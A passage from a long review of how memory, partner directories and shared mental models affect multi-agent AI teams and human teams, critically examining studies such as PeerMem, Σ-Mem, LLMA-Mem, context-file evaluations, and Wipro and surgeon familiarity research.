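These inputs resemble the Qwen results. Evidence holders' first answers had an average F1 of about 52, and when an asker and its peer disagreed, the revised answer matched the peer's 27% of the time from a cold start. Gemma's figures (4.1 points, an F1 of 37 and a 16% match rate) would give a gain of only about 0.2 points. The real process is more complicated, since agents consult three times per question and sometimes give up a correct answer. But with results as variable as Qwen's, an estimated gain of 0.7 points would need nearly 80 paired runs, not 12, before its interval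 excluded zero. The experiment therefore does not rule out a small benefit, but a gain of much more than one point looks unlikely on either model.

The agents were also limited to sending each other their answers, which averaged three or four words, without the passage or reasoning behind them. An agent that had one of the two facts needed to answer a question couldn't pass it on, and the asker couldn't tell a well-supported answer from a guess. In one case, an agent with evidence correctly answered "Mumbai", then changed its answer to "Unknown" after reading that answer from a peer with no evidence. If agents could explain themselves and adopted good advice 80% of the time, the hypothetical gain would rise from 0.7 to 2 points.

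Letting Qwen choose from the directory did not help either. During the first 40 questions, the researchers put each peer's record in the model's prompt and asked it to choose whose answer to read. It kept choosing mostly the same peers, and its F1 was 25.2, compared with 27.3 for random picks and 29.3 for MACE. Giving an agent an accurate file about its colleagues is therefore of little use if the agent chooses badly from it.

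In a further study, Chu and colleagues tested what happens when the directory goes out of date. They used a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and moved the evidence to two agents that had not held it during the learning phase. Warm memory then lowered F1 by 1.50 points compared with a cold start (interval −2.79 to −0.20). When roles stayed the same, the difference was −0.11 points.

The gap between these two effects, which they had chosen in advance as their comparison, was −1.38 points, with an interval of −3.50 to +0.73. This is too uncertain to establish that the change of roles made memory worse, though the direction is consistent with outdated routines. Agents with warm memory also picked themselves 5 points more often after the change, perhaps because former evidence holders kept going back to their own answers, which had earned good rewards before.

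PeerMem also had access to the correct answer after every revision, which most working teams don't. A team writing a report or choosing a supplier may wait months to learn whether a colleague's advice was right, or may never find out.

### Handing over the whole job

Memory has a more direct effect when the chosen agent's answer becomes the team's answer. Feng, Yang and Poria (2026) tested this in *Σ-Mem* with three small models that had different strengths, such as mathematics and answering questions about a text.

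Σ-Mem represents each question as φ, a list of numbers, and keeps a matrix M for each peer. After a question, it shrinks the old matrix slightly, then adds a multiple of φφᵀ if the peer was right or subtracts it if the peer was wrong. The peer's score on a new question is φᵀMφ, which equals its past right answers minus its wrong ones, with more weight on recent questions and on those similar to the new one. Σ-Mem can send the question to the peer with the highest score, or use the memory to adjust the judgement of a central model that reads all the answers.

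Feng and colleagues imitated a change in who is reliable by swapping two peers' answers on questions that the strongest peer got right and the other got wrong. When they swapped the answers on 90% of these questions, memory raised the accuracy of all five central models by 3 to 25 points. When they swapped only half, memory lowered the accuracy of four of the five by 2 to 4 points.

For anyone using the system, the second result is a failure, because those four models did better when they judged the answers without the memory. The researchers say the mechanism did not fail, because the history really was ambiguous, and that is fair as a description of the memory.

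A simpler directory also performed well in the 90% test. It kept one success rate for each peer, regardless of the question, and gradually gave older results less weight. It scored 75.2%, beating the memory-adjusted central model in three of the five cases. The swaps had made one peer right 75.8% of the time, so the directory mainly had to learn which peer that was. Without any swaps, it scored 51.4%, compared with 64% to 73% for Σ-Mem. Separate entries for different kinds of question are worth keeping when agents have real specialities.

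The gains were smaller on ordinary questions from six other benchmarks. Sending each question to the peer with the best record gave 60.7% accuracy, against 57.5% for always using the best single peer and 59.1% for a simple majority vote. A vote requires no memory, so the benefit of remembering was about 1.6 percentage points. Σ-Mem also received feedback after each question on whether each peer had been right, including those it hadn't picked, so it didn't need to explore. PeerMem got feedback only on what happened after it read the peer it chose.

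Qiao's agents also hand over work, and they keep separate records for different conditions. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, one agent specialised in quick local edits and the other in finding its way around a large codebase. Using a directory with one coding score per agent, they solved 22.3% of the problems. Giving each agent separate scores for isolated problems and for those with linked changes raised this to 26.5%, and adding the penalty for scores based on little evidence raised it to 31.4%.

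Almost all of the improvement came from problems with linked changes, where the success rate rose from 8.4% to 24.8%. With a single score, the quick editor had been given jobs it couldn't do because of its good record on easy problems. But both directories store information about partners, so the nine-point gain measures the value of a more detailed directory, not of having one at all.

Some of Qiao's other results call for more caution. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, the paper reports 44.2% accuracy overall. But given its task counts and its scores on the easiest and hardest levels, overall accuracy could be at most about 40%, even if the agents had solved every mid-level task. The tests of sudden changes in ability are simulations, and they compare Qiao's system with a central coordinator that updates its records only once every 20 tasks.

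### A colleague described in words

An agent's directory can also be a written description of its partners. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had agents rate their partners from 1 to 7 on eight traits, such as reliability and trustworthiness, and add a sentence or two of evidence for each rating.

They first tested the idea in simple games. In the Stag Hunt, two players each earn 5 if both hunt the stag, but a player who hunts it alone earns nothing. Hunting hare always earns 2. The best choice depends on whether the partner will cooperate and whether it is good at hunting. The partner was a program with fixed tendencies. Agents that wrote profiles as they played earned 15% less than the best possible amount, while agents that only reasoned about the history of the game earned 65% less.

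One variation tested whether a profile is useful without the record of the game it came from. An agent played 25 rounds, wrote a profile of its partner, and then began a new game against a partner with the same tendencies. It kept the profile but could not update it or see the earlier game. These agents made about as many good choices as agents that revised their profiles after every round, and they did better early on, when the other agents had little information about their partners.

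This is a close AI counterpart to the written skill profiles that helped the radio builders, and it supports the view that a file can provide some of the benefit of shared history. But the game made the profile easy to use, because there are only two possible moves, and knowing that a partner nearly always hunts hare almost settles which one the agent should choose.

In Werewolf, a game of hidden enemies, the usefulness of agents' profiles of one another depended on which model wrote them. Agents running on GPT-4o-mini scored 25.3 without profiles, 29.5 with profiles that the same model wrote during the game, and 36.5 with profiles written by Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini tended to write generic, pleasant profiles of everyone, which don't help an agent decide whom to trust. In coding, the two models' profiles were about equally useful, probably because error messages make a colleague's failures hard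 to overlook.

### Remembering the work instead of the colleagues

All of these systems rely on partner memory, which is information about particular colleagues. Agents can also keep task memory, which is information about how to do the work and should stay useful when their colleagues change.

LLMA-Mem has both a memory of past tasks and a transactive memory of the agents. After each task, it saves a record of what happened and up to three lessons. Every five tasks, it groups similar lessons and, where at least two of the tasks succeeded, writes a reusable procedure with its own success rate. The transactive memory records each agent's success rate and specialities, and which combinations of agents suit which tasks.

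*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* tested the memory system LLMA-Mem with four models on 100 tasks in each of coding, research and database work. The scores give equal weight to the quality of the result and of the communication. Compared with no memory, LLMA-Mem raised the average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, typically by about one point and at most by 5.9. The exception was Qwen3-next-80B on research tasks, where the average fell from 50.13 to 49.54, although the paper reports an improvement in every setting. LLMA-Mem also beat two rival memory systems in eight of the 12 combinations.

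That fall may be misleading, because the paper calculates a running average after each task and then averages those running averages. The first task counts about 500 times as much as the hundredth, and the first half of the tasks carries about 84% of the weight. This is a strange way to measure learning, since memory should help most towards the end. In the case that fell, the plain average of the two component scores rose from 51.4 to 55.8, which suggests that the improvement came late.

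A smaller set of experiments used Qwen3-32B on coding tasks to compare private, shared and mixed memory. The experiments also varied how often the system wrote new procedures.

| Memory | New procedures every | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.0 |
| Private | 5 tasks | 49.4 |
| Shared | 5 tasks | 48.6 |
| Mixed | 5 tasks | 46.9 |
| Private | 2 tasks | 45.1 |
| Private | 10 tasks | 46.9 |
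| Private | 20 tasks | 47.3 |

Private memory stores scored higher than shared ones. The paper attributes this to agents in different roles learning different things, so a tester drawing on a shared store may retrieve advice that only makes sense for a programmer. A shared store also lets one agent's error spread to the others. But the gap was less than a point, on one model and one kind of work, and could easily reverse elsewhere.

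Four of the six memory versions did worse than no memory. The main results use the version that did best in this comparison, private memory with new procedures every five tasks, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

On 16 research tasks, teams of seven agents scored higher than a single agent with all four models, but scores did not always rise as teams grew. With Qwen3-32B, three agents (59.2) scored slightly higher than five (58.5), and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, five (62.6) scored slightly higher than seven (62.2). The seven Claude agents used more than six times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes, as one agent. The paper concludes that good memory can let a small team beat a larger one, but every team in this comparison had the same kind of memory, so the results can't show how much memory contributed.

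The paper also reports that LLMA-Mem reduces token use by 19.4% to 171.7% compared with the rival memory systems. A reduction can't exceed 100%, so the percentages probably express the rivals' extra use as a share of LLMA-Mem's own. In that case, the largest figure means a rival used 2.7 times as many tokens as LLMA-Mem, which is a saving of about 63%.

None of these experiments shows whether LLMA-Mem's agents benefit from remembering one another, because none removes only the transactive part. According to the paper, planning draws on this part, but the printed prompt for agents' actions has slots only for past events and procedures. The success rates may not distinguish the agents well either. In coding and research, a task counts as a success when the whole team's score passes a threshold, so agents that always work on the same tasks could have identical success rates.

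### Telling the two kinds of memory apart

Task memory and partner memory can be hard to separate even when they are written down. In one procedure stored by LLMA-Mem, Agent1 writes a first version of the code before anyone starts planning, and Agent2 then contacts Agent1 about the design and adds what is missing. This seems to be advice about the order of work, which would still apply if a different agent took Agent1's role. But if the procedure works because Agent1 happens to write good first versions, some of its value depends on Agent1.

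A better test would give some agents only task notes, some only notes about their partners, some both and some neither. The researchers would later replace the partners with agents of different abilities. Task notes should keep most of their value after the switch, while partner notes should lose theirs and might do harm until results from the new partners replaced the old ones.

The same test could compare asking a colleague for advice with handing over the job. Low adoption of advice may explain why memory did so little for PeerMem's answers, but PeerMem and Σ-Mem also used different models, questions and feedback. If the test kept all of these fixed and changed only what happens after an agent picks a colleague, it would show how much of the difference adoption explains.

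## How shared mental models let a team coordinate, and what AI members share

A directory of who knows what is useful when there is time to ask. When there isn't, as when a warning comes on during descent, a team has to rely on its shared mental model.

*Evaluating shared mental model measures* sets out the usual argument for the value of shared mental models. Members who see the work in the same way can predict what the others will do, which helps them coordinate, and better coordination leads to better results. The argument can fail at any step. A first officer may predict exactly what the captain will need but be too busy to provide it, and a crew can coordinate perfectly while carrying out the wrong procedure.

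With AI agents, the overlap can have a different origin, because two copies of one model have much in common before they have worked together. A person and an agent may share a project folder for months and still understand the plans in it differently.

### Maps of the task and maps of the team

In 1993, Janis Cannon-Bowers and colleagues proposed that members of an effective team share mental models of four things: their equipment, their task, how they work together, and one another. Later researchers, including Lim and Klein in *Team mental models and team performance* (2006), combined these into two. The taskwork model covers equipment and procedures. For pilots, this includes knowing which systems fail when hydraulic pressure drops. The teamwork model covers the members and how they interact, such as who reads the checklist while the other pilot flies.

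Researchers can score either model for similarity (how closely members' models match one another) or accuracy (how closely they match an expert's).

Lim and Klein measured both with relatedness ratings. They gave soldiers 14 statements about taskwork, one of which was about maintaining weapons in the field, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how related each pair of statements was. Fourteen statements make 91 pairs (14 × 13 ÷ 2). A program called Pathfinder then turned each soldier's ratings into a network, keeping a direct link between two statements only if no chain through other statements connected them more closely. The similarity of two soldiers' networks is:

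similarity = links found in both networks ÷ distinct links found in either

If two soldiers' networks have 15 links each and share five, there are 25 distinct links and the similarity score is 5/25, or .20. A team's similarity score is the average over all pairs of members. To measure accuracy, Lim and Klein compared each soldier's network with one averaged from the ratings of three army captains.

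To make a concept map, members arrange actions in a meaningful order, sometimes for their teammates as well as themselves, which captures the sequence of the work. Lim and Klein thought this too demanding for large teams with many kinds of task. Questionnaires are easier, but they record how strongly members agree with each statement, not how members connect ideas.

In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) pooled 23 studies to test whether the way researchers measure shared mental models affects the results. Similarity between members' mental models correlated with teamwork behaviour at .27 when researchers used relatedness ratings, at .17 with concept maps or card sorting, and at −.05 with questionnaires. Similarity correlated positively with performance under all of these methods.

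The paper presents ratings as clearly better than concept maps at predicting teamwork, but the evidence is thin. It reports a 90% confidence interval of .27 to .27 for the .27, which can't be right for an average from 271 teams. With an ordinary margin of error, the gap between .27 and .17 could easily be due to chance. Results vary so much across the questionnaire studies that their average means little.

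With all these methods, researchers can measure only what they think to ask about, as Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2023) point out in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*. The question can also change the answer. For instance, asking people how trustworthy an AI is may make them more sceptical of it.

### Simulated flights and infantry sections

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) studied 56 pairs of undergraduates who flew combat missions in a PC flight simulator. Each student rated how task concepts were related to each other, and did the same for team concepts. Pairs whose ratings were more similar on either set later worked together and performed better.

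Once the analysis accounted for how well a pair coordinated, cooperated and communicated, similar mental models had no further detectable benefit for performance. Lim and Klein report that the direct link between similarity and performance was not significant, so the case for a benefit depends on two separate findings, that similarity was associated with better teamwork and that better teamwork was associated with better performance.

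The link between similar maps and teamwork may also be weak. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus list a study of 56 teams, probably this one, in which similarity correlated with teamwork at only .17. With so few teams, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −.10 to .41.

Lim and Klein's study tested the similarity and accuracy of mental models outside the laboratory. The Singapore army had randomly assigned conscripts to 71 combat teams of seven or eight, and each team then trained together. After ten weeks, the soldiers and their team leaders completed the ratings. Three weeks later, each team spent a day in the jungle on six tasks, such as laying an ambush and evacuating the injured, while assessors rated how efficiently and well it did them.

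| Model | Correlation of similarity with performance | Correlation of accuracy with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Taskwork | .29 | .42 |
| Teamwork | .21 | .23 |

For taskwork, accuracy has the stronger raw correlation with performance, but similarity has the larger weight (.32, against .19 for accuracy) when the analysis includes both measures and adjusts for the team's battalion. Accuracy is then significant only in a one-sided test (the two-sided p-value is about .10). The three battalions had different trainers and assessors, and battalion alone explained 29% of the variation in performance, so part of the raw correlation for accuracy may come from differences between battalions. Similarity and accuracy together explained another 19%, which is a good deal for any measure of teamwork, but the study doesn't settle which of them matters more.

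The soldiers' maps also had little in common, with an average similarity of .20 after ten weeks of living and training together. The three captains' taskwork maps scored .71 with one another, and two random networks of 15 links each would score about .09. Even modest overlap seems to have gone with better performance, though both may have come from something else, such as more capable soldiers.

*Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (Resick, Mitchelson and colleagues, 2010) studied 67 three-person teams on a simulated search-and-capture task. Teams with higher average cognitive ability had more similar and more accurate mental models. Accuracy was correlated with achieving the goal and with members' sense that they coordinated well. Similarity was correlated with neither of these, but it was correlated with team viability, which is roughly whether a team can and wants to keep working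 together.

If that pattern holds generally, people may be happy to stay in a team because its members agree, whether or not they are right. Other results conflict. Lim and Klein cite one earlier study that found a benefit from accuracy and another that found none. In a third study, from 2005, the quality of members' maps had no effect by itself, but teams did best when they shared a good map of their teamwork.

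### Agreeing on the wrong map

An invented example shows how much similarity and accuracy can differ. Suppose an expert maps a software project by marking each of ten possible links as present or absent, such as whether a change to the login page affects payments. Two copies of one AI model fill in the same map, and so do two agents that run on different models.

| | Two copies | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|
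| Links on which they agree | 9 | 6 |
| Links on which each matches the expert | 5 and 6 | 8 and 8 |
| Both right | 5 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | 1 | 4 |

Someone who saw only the level of agreement would prefer the copies, although they are much less accurate. On five links, at least one copy is wrong, but the copies disagree on only one of these, so comparing their maps would miss the errors on the other four. The mixed pair disagree on every link that either of them has wrong, so comparing maps would show them which links to check, though they would still have to find out who is right on each.

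Accurate members must agree with each other to some extent. If two agents each match the expert on eight of ten links, they have at most four errors between them, so they must agree on at least six links. If each matches on nine, they must agree on at least eight. This may be one reason similarity and accuracy correlated at .57 in the soldiers' taskwork maps. But agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two agents can agree on all ten links and have them all wrong.

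Agreement is stronger evidence of accuracy when errors are independent. If two people each get 80% of yes-or-no links right and make their mistakes independently, they will be right on about 94% of the links they agree on (.64 ÷ .68). The copies in the example are right on only five of the nine, or 56%, because they make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter most when one copy is supposed to check the other's work.

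The copies' one advantage is that each can predict the other nine times out of ten. If they have to meet without sending a message, they will probably both go to the same place, even if it is the wrong one, while the mixed pair would need to talk first.

### When one member is a person

Andrews and colleagues argue that in a human–AI team, both the person and the AI agent need a mental model of the team. Their review found that inconsistent terms and a lack of good measures were holding the research back.

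In practice, the person does most of the modelling. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research paper, notes that explanations can help people learn how a system behaves and where it makes mistakes, while the system often keeps no model of the person. The regular users Meske and colleagues interviewed described the same imbalance when they complained that the AI forgot them between chats.

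Language models may also skip the work of establishing shared understanding. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Omar Shaikh and colleagues in which models took fewer steps to establish understanding than people did in the same kinds of conversation. These steps include asking what someone meant and acknowledging what they said. The models seemed to respond as if the understanding already existed. An agent with a good memory could have the same problem, since notes about last month's project don't help if the agent acts on this month's request without checking what it means.

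A direct test would have the person and the agent each fill in the same map, then predict how the other had filled it in. One might predict much better than the other, and a single score for the team's overlap would hide this. The researchers would also need to check behaviour, because an agent could fill in the map correctly and then act on some other understanding of the task. Lindley and colleagues distinguish what a machine represents from whether its actions fit with other people's.

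Another approach is to follow what members say as they work. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) tried this with 20 pairs of people who had to photograph objects in a video game. One partner had written descriptions of the objects and the other had binoculars. A language model read the transcripts, tracked what each partner seemed to believe, and flagged four kinds of mismatch: contradictions between the partners, knowledge that only one of them had, false beliefs, and unsupported beliefs.

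The model flagged 1,447 mismatches, about one for every 27 seconds of play. Most were omissions, where one partner lacked something the other knew. Some of these are probably harmless, since specialists are supposed to know different things. The method infers omissions partly from what people don't say, so it might record an omission when a partner understood but kept quiet. That would be a serious flaw when studying a team that coordinates without talking. The same method could work on conversations between people and AI agents, although these pairs were all human.

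### Files that stay the same while their meaning changes

People and agents who work at different times often rely on files to maintain a shared understanding. Lindley and colleagues argue that files aren't enough, because a plan can sit unchanged in a folder while the work changes. They use the term "coordination continuity" for how well members keep a workable basis for acting together as the work changes.

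Their account distinguishes what a file says from whether it still applies. A goal written in March may still be in force, a later decision may have replaced it, or some members may never have accepted it. The text is the same in each case, so an agent reading it can't tell which case applies unless somebody has recorded the change. The team therefore goes through a cycle in which members build a shared understanding, act on it, come to understand things differently and have to rebuild it. Rebuilding matters most just before an action that would be hard to undo or that other people's work will depend on.

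The paper draws on three cases. The first is a scientific team that works with biological data and keeps its notes, specifications and data definitions in a repository called Common Context. Lindley and colleagues interviewed four members and observed five working sessions between March and June 2026. The team had its agent ask questions one at a time before it wrote any analysis code. Three people gave three different answers to one question, and had not realised that they disagreed. These sessions gave members a shared understanding, but much of what they said to each other never reached the agent or the files. When someone passed on code that an agent had written, the next person could see what it did but often not why.

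The second case covers seven members of a machine-learning research team. They realigned their understanding at regular meetings, including a review every two weeks. Between meetings, members who thought they were pursuing the same objective had slightly different ideas of what would count as success, and often nobody noticed until the next meeting. Agents made it harder to maintain a shared understanding because they produced more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

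The third is the researchers' own workplace, a repository they call the Assembly, where people and agents share goals, specifications and meeting records. The agents consulted the written goals first, but these tended to stay the same while the team's intentions developed in discussion. There were 186 transcripts of those discussions by the time of writing, too many for anyone to know what an agent was taking into account.

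These cases illustrate the framework but don't test it, as Lindley and colleagues say. The cases helped produce the framework, so they aren't independent evidence for it. The researchers described their own workplace in one case and used AI to help analyse the other two. None of the cases shows how often drift caused a mistake or how serious the consequences were. Researchers could test the framework properly by giving several teams the same files, changing the goal halfway through, and prompting only some teams to review their plans before the next important step.

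Even so, the cases suggest two limits on how much a file can help a newcomer. Reasons for past decisions were missing mainly because nobody wrote them down, and a more careful team could fix that. But no one writing a goal in March can record that it will stop applying in June, so someone has to notice the change when it happens.

### Do shared files help at all?

Lindley and colleagues support their claim that access to information is not enough by citing *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026). This study tested context files, which tell a coding agent about a project's structure, tools and conventions. It used four combinations of coding agent and model, with 300 tasks from well-known software projects and 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written context files.

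Files that the agents generated for themselves raised the cost of a task by 20% to 23% on average and slightly lowered the success rate, though the drop could be chance. Files written by developers raised the cost by a similar amount. They also raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be chance too (p = .21), but they did significantly better than the generated files (p = .038). Costs rose because the agents generally followed the instructions in the files, which led them to explore and test more.

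Lindley and colleagues describe the result correctly, but they say it suggests recorded context is "necessary but not sufficient" for coordinated work. The study doesn't show that context files are necessary, since the agents did about as well without them. An agent without the files could still find much of the same information in the code and the project's other documents. The study doesn't test coordination either, because each agent worked alone on a single task.

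The finding that agents followed the instructions may matter more for teams. If several agents follow the same file about naming, testing and style, each can partly predict what the others will produce. This could help them coordinate even if it doesn't help any of them solve a problem alone.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller scale with newer models, using 17 tasks from three projects. Claude Code passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one. Codex passed 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. The study is too small to show much about success rates, since by the paper's calculation it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43% of the time.

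Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because each tested only one company's agents, on tasks that were too easy or too hard for the other company's. But Gloaguen and colleagues tested both Claude Code and Codex, along with Alibaba's Qwen Code, so this can't explain their result.

One project in Khatri's study does show how a file can help. The file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes to run. With the warning in its instructions, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished about 24% sooner. There were only five tasks, so this could be chance, but the warning plausibly helped because it gave Claude a fact about the project that it would otherwise have had to learn by waiting for the tests to finish.

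### What copies share before they start

Two copies of one model have the same weights and often many of the same instructions, so they are likely to know the same facts and break up a task in similar ways. But they don't share what each has read since it started. In Chu and colleagues' experiment, copies sometimes gave different answers because they had read different passages.

Simple probability shows what the common weights are worth when agents can't send messages. Suppose two agents have to save their work under the same one of ten file names. A model picks its favourite name 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Two copies match if they happen to pick the same name:

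chance of a match = .70² + 9 × .033² ≈ .50

Two different models with equally strong but different favourites would match only about 6% of the time. If they had the same favourite, they would match as often as the copies do. Copies have an advantage on average in games of this kind, because for any two models that choose independently, the mixed pair matches no more often than the average of the two pairs of copies.

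The advantage disappears when the agents need to do different things. Suppose one has to write the code and the other has to test it. If each copy independently chooses to write with probability *p*, they divide the work correctly with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. If both copies always make the same choice, they never divide it correctly. Two agents with different preferences could do much better if one usually chose to write and the other usually chose to test.

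Designers can solve this easily by giving the copies different labels. If one agent knows it is number 1, the other knows it is number 2, and both assume that number 1 writes the code, they will divide the work correctly even if they have never worked together. Airline pilots similarly follow shared procedures in which they have different roles. A fixed role could provide some of what human teams get from experience, as long as the model's conventions cover the situation.

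These calculations leave out accuracy, which the ten-link example suggests could be a serious problem for copies. They also assume that the copies stay the same, but an upgrade to one of them could suddenly remove much of the overlap. An experiment could compare pairs of copies with mixed pairs on the same work, with and without messages between the agents, and score coordination separately from correctness. It should include tasks that require the agents to make the same choice and tasks that require different choices, because using only one kind of task would favour one kind of pair.

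### An alignment score for AI teams

*Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds a score for shared understanding into a simulated software company. A manager agent and 4 to 16 worker agents, all running on the same model, divide up a project. At each step, an agent can work, send or answer a message, or hold a meeting, and all of these take simulated time.

Each agent has an Alignment Factor for each of its tasks, from .01 to 1, which is meant to represent how well it understands the task. Everyone starts at .30. When an agent receives a message, a language model that acts as part of the simulator judges how useful the message was and adjusts the score. The score then determines how much the agent gets done:

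effective progress = hours worked × Alignment Factor

Lu and colleagues compared agents that never communicated, agents that communicated without delays, and agents that took the time cost into account.

| Project and policy | Final alignment | Hours to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour project, no communication | .30 | 20.0 |
| 24-hour project, free communication | .63 | 14.5 |
| 24-hour project, cost-aware communication | .68 | 13.0 |
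| 40-hour project, no communication | .30 | 33.5 |
| 40-hour project, free communication | .65 | 28.0 |
| 40-hour project, cost-aware communication | .55 | 24.8 |

The results can't show that understanding makes AI teams faster, because the formula guarantees that outcome. An agent with a score of .60 makes exactly twice as much progress per hour as one with .30. Progress is also measured in simulated hours, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't mean the software works.

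The simulation can show how agents behave when communication takes time. On the larger project, agents that communicated freely reached a higher alignment score but spent 14.6 hours on alignment. Agents that accounted for the time spent 7.0 hours and finished the project sooner, so a team can spend too long getting everyone to understand the work. The abstract reports over 40% higher efficiency than unconstrained interaction, but the main results show an improvement of only 9% to 13%.

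The Alignment Factor is inspired by shared mental models but doesn't measure them. It rates each agent's grasp of its own task and never compares two agents, so two agents could both score .90 while planning incompatible changes to the same code. It is therefore closer to a measure of accuracy than of similarity, and a doubtful one. According to the paper, the simulator evaluates messages using the true facts of the project, but the printed prompt contains only the task's description, the messages and the agent's progress, so a confident, specific wrong answer might well raise the score.

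The simulation also can't show what copies of the same model already share when they join a team, because every agent starts with a score of .30 whether or not its teammates run on the same model. To find out, Lu and colleagues could have each agent draw its own map of the project before the first message, compare the maps with one another and with an expert's, and then run the software the team writes.

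## How much working together before improves human teams

Measuring a directory or a shared mental model requires asking people what they know, but researchers can measure team familiarity using only records of who has worked with whom. Companies and hospitals keep such records for thousands of people, so researchers can compare familiarity with results such as software defects and patients' deaths. But the records don't show what people gained from their time together.

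The usual formula is:

familiarity = joint projects, added up over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

A team of *N* people has *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of four has six. Suppose Ana and Ben have done three projects together, Ana and Chloe two, and Ben and Chloe one, while Dev is new to all of them. Dividing the six joint projects by the six pairs gives a team familiarity of 1. If another newcomer replaces Chloe, only Ana and Ben's three projects still count, and familiarity falls to 3/6, or 0.5. If the newcomer replaces Ana instead, it falls to 1/6, because she took part in five of the six joint projects.

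Very different teams can have the same average familiarity. A four-person team scores 1 if every pair has done one project together, but also if Ana and Ben have done six and the other pairs none. Espinosa, Clark and Carter (2018) propose studying the network of ties within a team instead of a single average in *Understanding Shared Familiarity and Team Performance through Network Analytics*. The formula also gives a pair's tenth project as much weight as their first, although they probably learn less about each other from the tenth.

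### Software teams at Wipro

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Wipro, an Indian software services company that breaks up its teams after each project and assigns the members to new ones. *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance* (Huckman, Staats and Upton, 2009) found that teams performed better when their members had worked together more. Members' years in a particular role were also associated with better performance, but their years at the company had no consistent link with it.

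*The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact* (Huckman and Staats, 2013) covers 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees at Wipro. A 50% increase in team familiarity was associated with 19% fewer defects and 30% smaller deviations from budget.

Absolute numbers from *Unpacking Team Familiarity* (Staats, 2012) make these percentages easier to judge. Staats studied 638 Wipro projects completed between 2004 and 2006 and counted how many projects each pair of team members had done together in the previous three years. The average was only 0.40 per pair, and the median team had 12 members, or 66 pairs. A team of that size with average familiarity would have about 26 joint projects summed across its pairs, and a 50% rise would add 13 more. If six members had done one extra project together, that would add 15, one for each pair among them.

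The benefit is also smaller than it sounds. Staats's figures imply that the average project missed its estimated hours by a little under 5%. If the earlier projects were similar, a 30% reduction in that gap would be about 1.4 percentage points. That is useful to a company whose main cost is its staff, but too small to rescue a failing project.

Staats then examined which kinds of shared experience mattered. He separated projects that two people had done at the same site from those they had done at different sites, typically one in India and one at the customer's office. In a second analysis, he separated the project manager's experience with the engineers from the engineers' experience with one another. The table shows what was associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each kind of familiarity.

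| Past work together | Deviation from planned hours | Delay | Defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the same site | 2.3 points lower | Lower | 27.2% fewer |
| At different sites | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Manager with engineers | 2.6 points lower | Lower | No clear change |
| Engineers with one another | No clear change | No clear change | 28.9% fewer |

Staats also tested whether the effects in each pair of rows differed from each other, which is a stricter test than noting that one is significant and the other isn't. The differences were significant, except that the one between same-site and different-site experience was not quite significant for delay. But the two kinds of familiarity in the lower rows were fairly closely correlated (.67), so the analysis may not have separated them cleanly.

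The pattern fits how the company worked. A manager could track hours and deadlines in Wipro's project software and move work to someone better suited to it, which is easier if the manager knows the engineers. Defects are harder for a manager to see. Engineers found them by reviewing one another's code, and one told Staats that it helps to know a colleague's style and usual mistakes.

The weak result for different sites is less encouraging for teams that meet only online. But two people could be listed on the same project without having worked together much, and Staats had no record of how much time each pair spent together.

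In another follow-up, *Fluid Tasks and Fluid Teams*, Huckman and Staats (2011) tested whether familiarity helps when a customer changes the requirements during a project. They expected familiar teams to cope better, but found no significant evidence of this in effort, schedule or quality. Teams whose members had each worked for a wide range of customers did cope better.

Familiarity helped more when team members had experience with different customers. These teams kept closer to their planned hours and deadlines when their members were familiar with one another, but familiarity made no clear difference to defects or to whether they delivered exactly on time. One manager described a team that needed a backup tool and discovered that one of its engineers had already built one for another customer. Teammates who had worked with him before might have known to ask him.

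Huckman and Staats (2013) list responding to change as one of five reasons familiarity helps. Their own test doesn't support this claim, though it doesn't rule it out.

### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

A good engineer may take most of her skill to a new team, or she may lose part of it until she gets to know her colleagues. The Wipro studies can't easily separate these possibilities. Surgeons who divide their time between hospitals offer a better test, because the same person works with different staff during the same few months.

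In *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, Huckman and Pisano (2003) studied more than 38,000 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 Pennsylvania hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average three-month period, about 30% of the surgeons operated at more than one hospital. Most surgeons worked under contract, while the nurses, anaesthetists and technicians usually belonged to one hospital.

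Huckman and Pisano estimated each patient's risk of dying in hospital, accounting for how ill the patient was and the recent death rates of the surgeon and the hospital. They then counted the bypasses the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, separating those at the same hospital from those elsewhere. If practice improved only a surgeon's personal skill, operations at either place should have helped equally.

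When a surgeon's number of operations at a hospital rose by one standard deviation, the risk of patient death there was associated with a fall of 0.34 percentage points, from a typical predicted risk of 1.8%. A similar rise in the surgeon's operations at other hospitals was associated with a fall of 0.01 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Personal skill still mattered, since surgeons whose patients had higher death rates across all their hospitals in one quarter tended to have worse results in the next.

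Huckman and Pisano cite as a stark example a surgeon who lost 0.7% of his patients at the hospital where he did about two-thirds of his operations and 6.8% at another. After they adjusted for how ill the patients were, the death rate at the second hospital was still five times as high.

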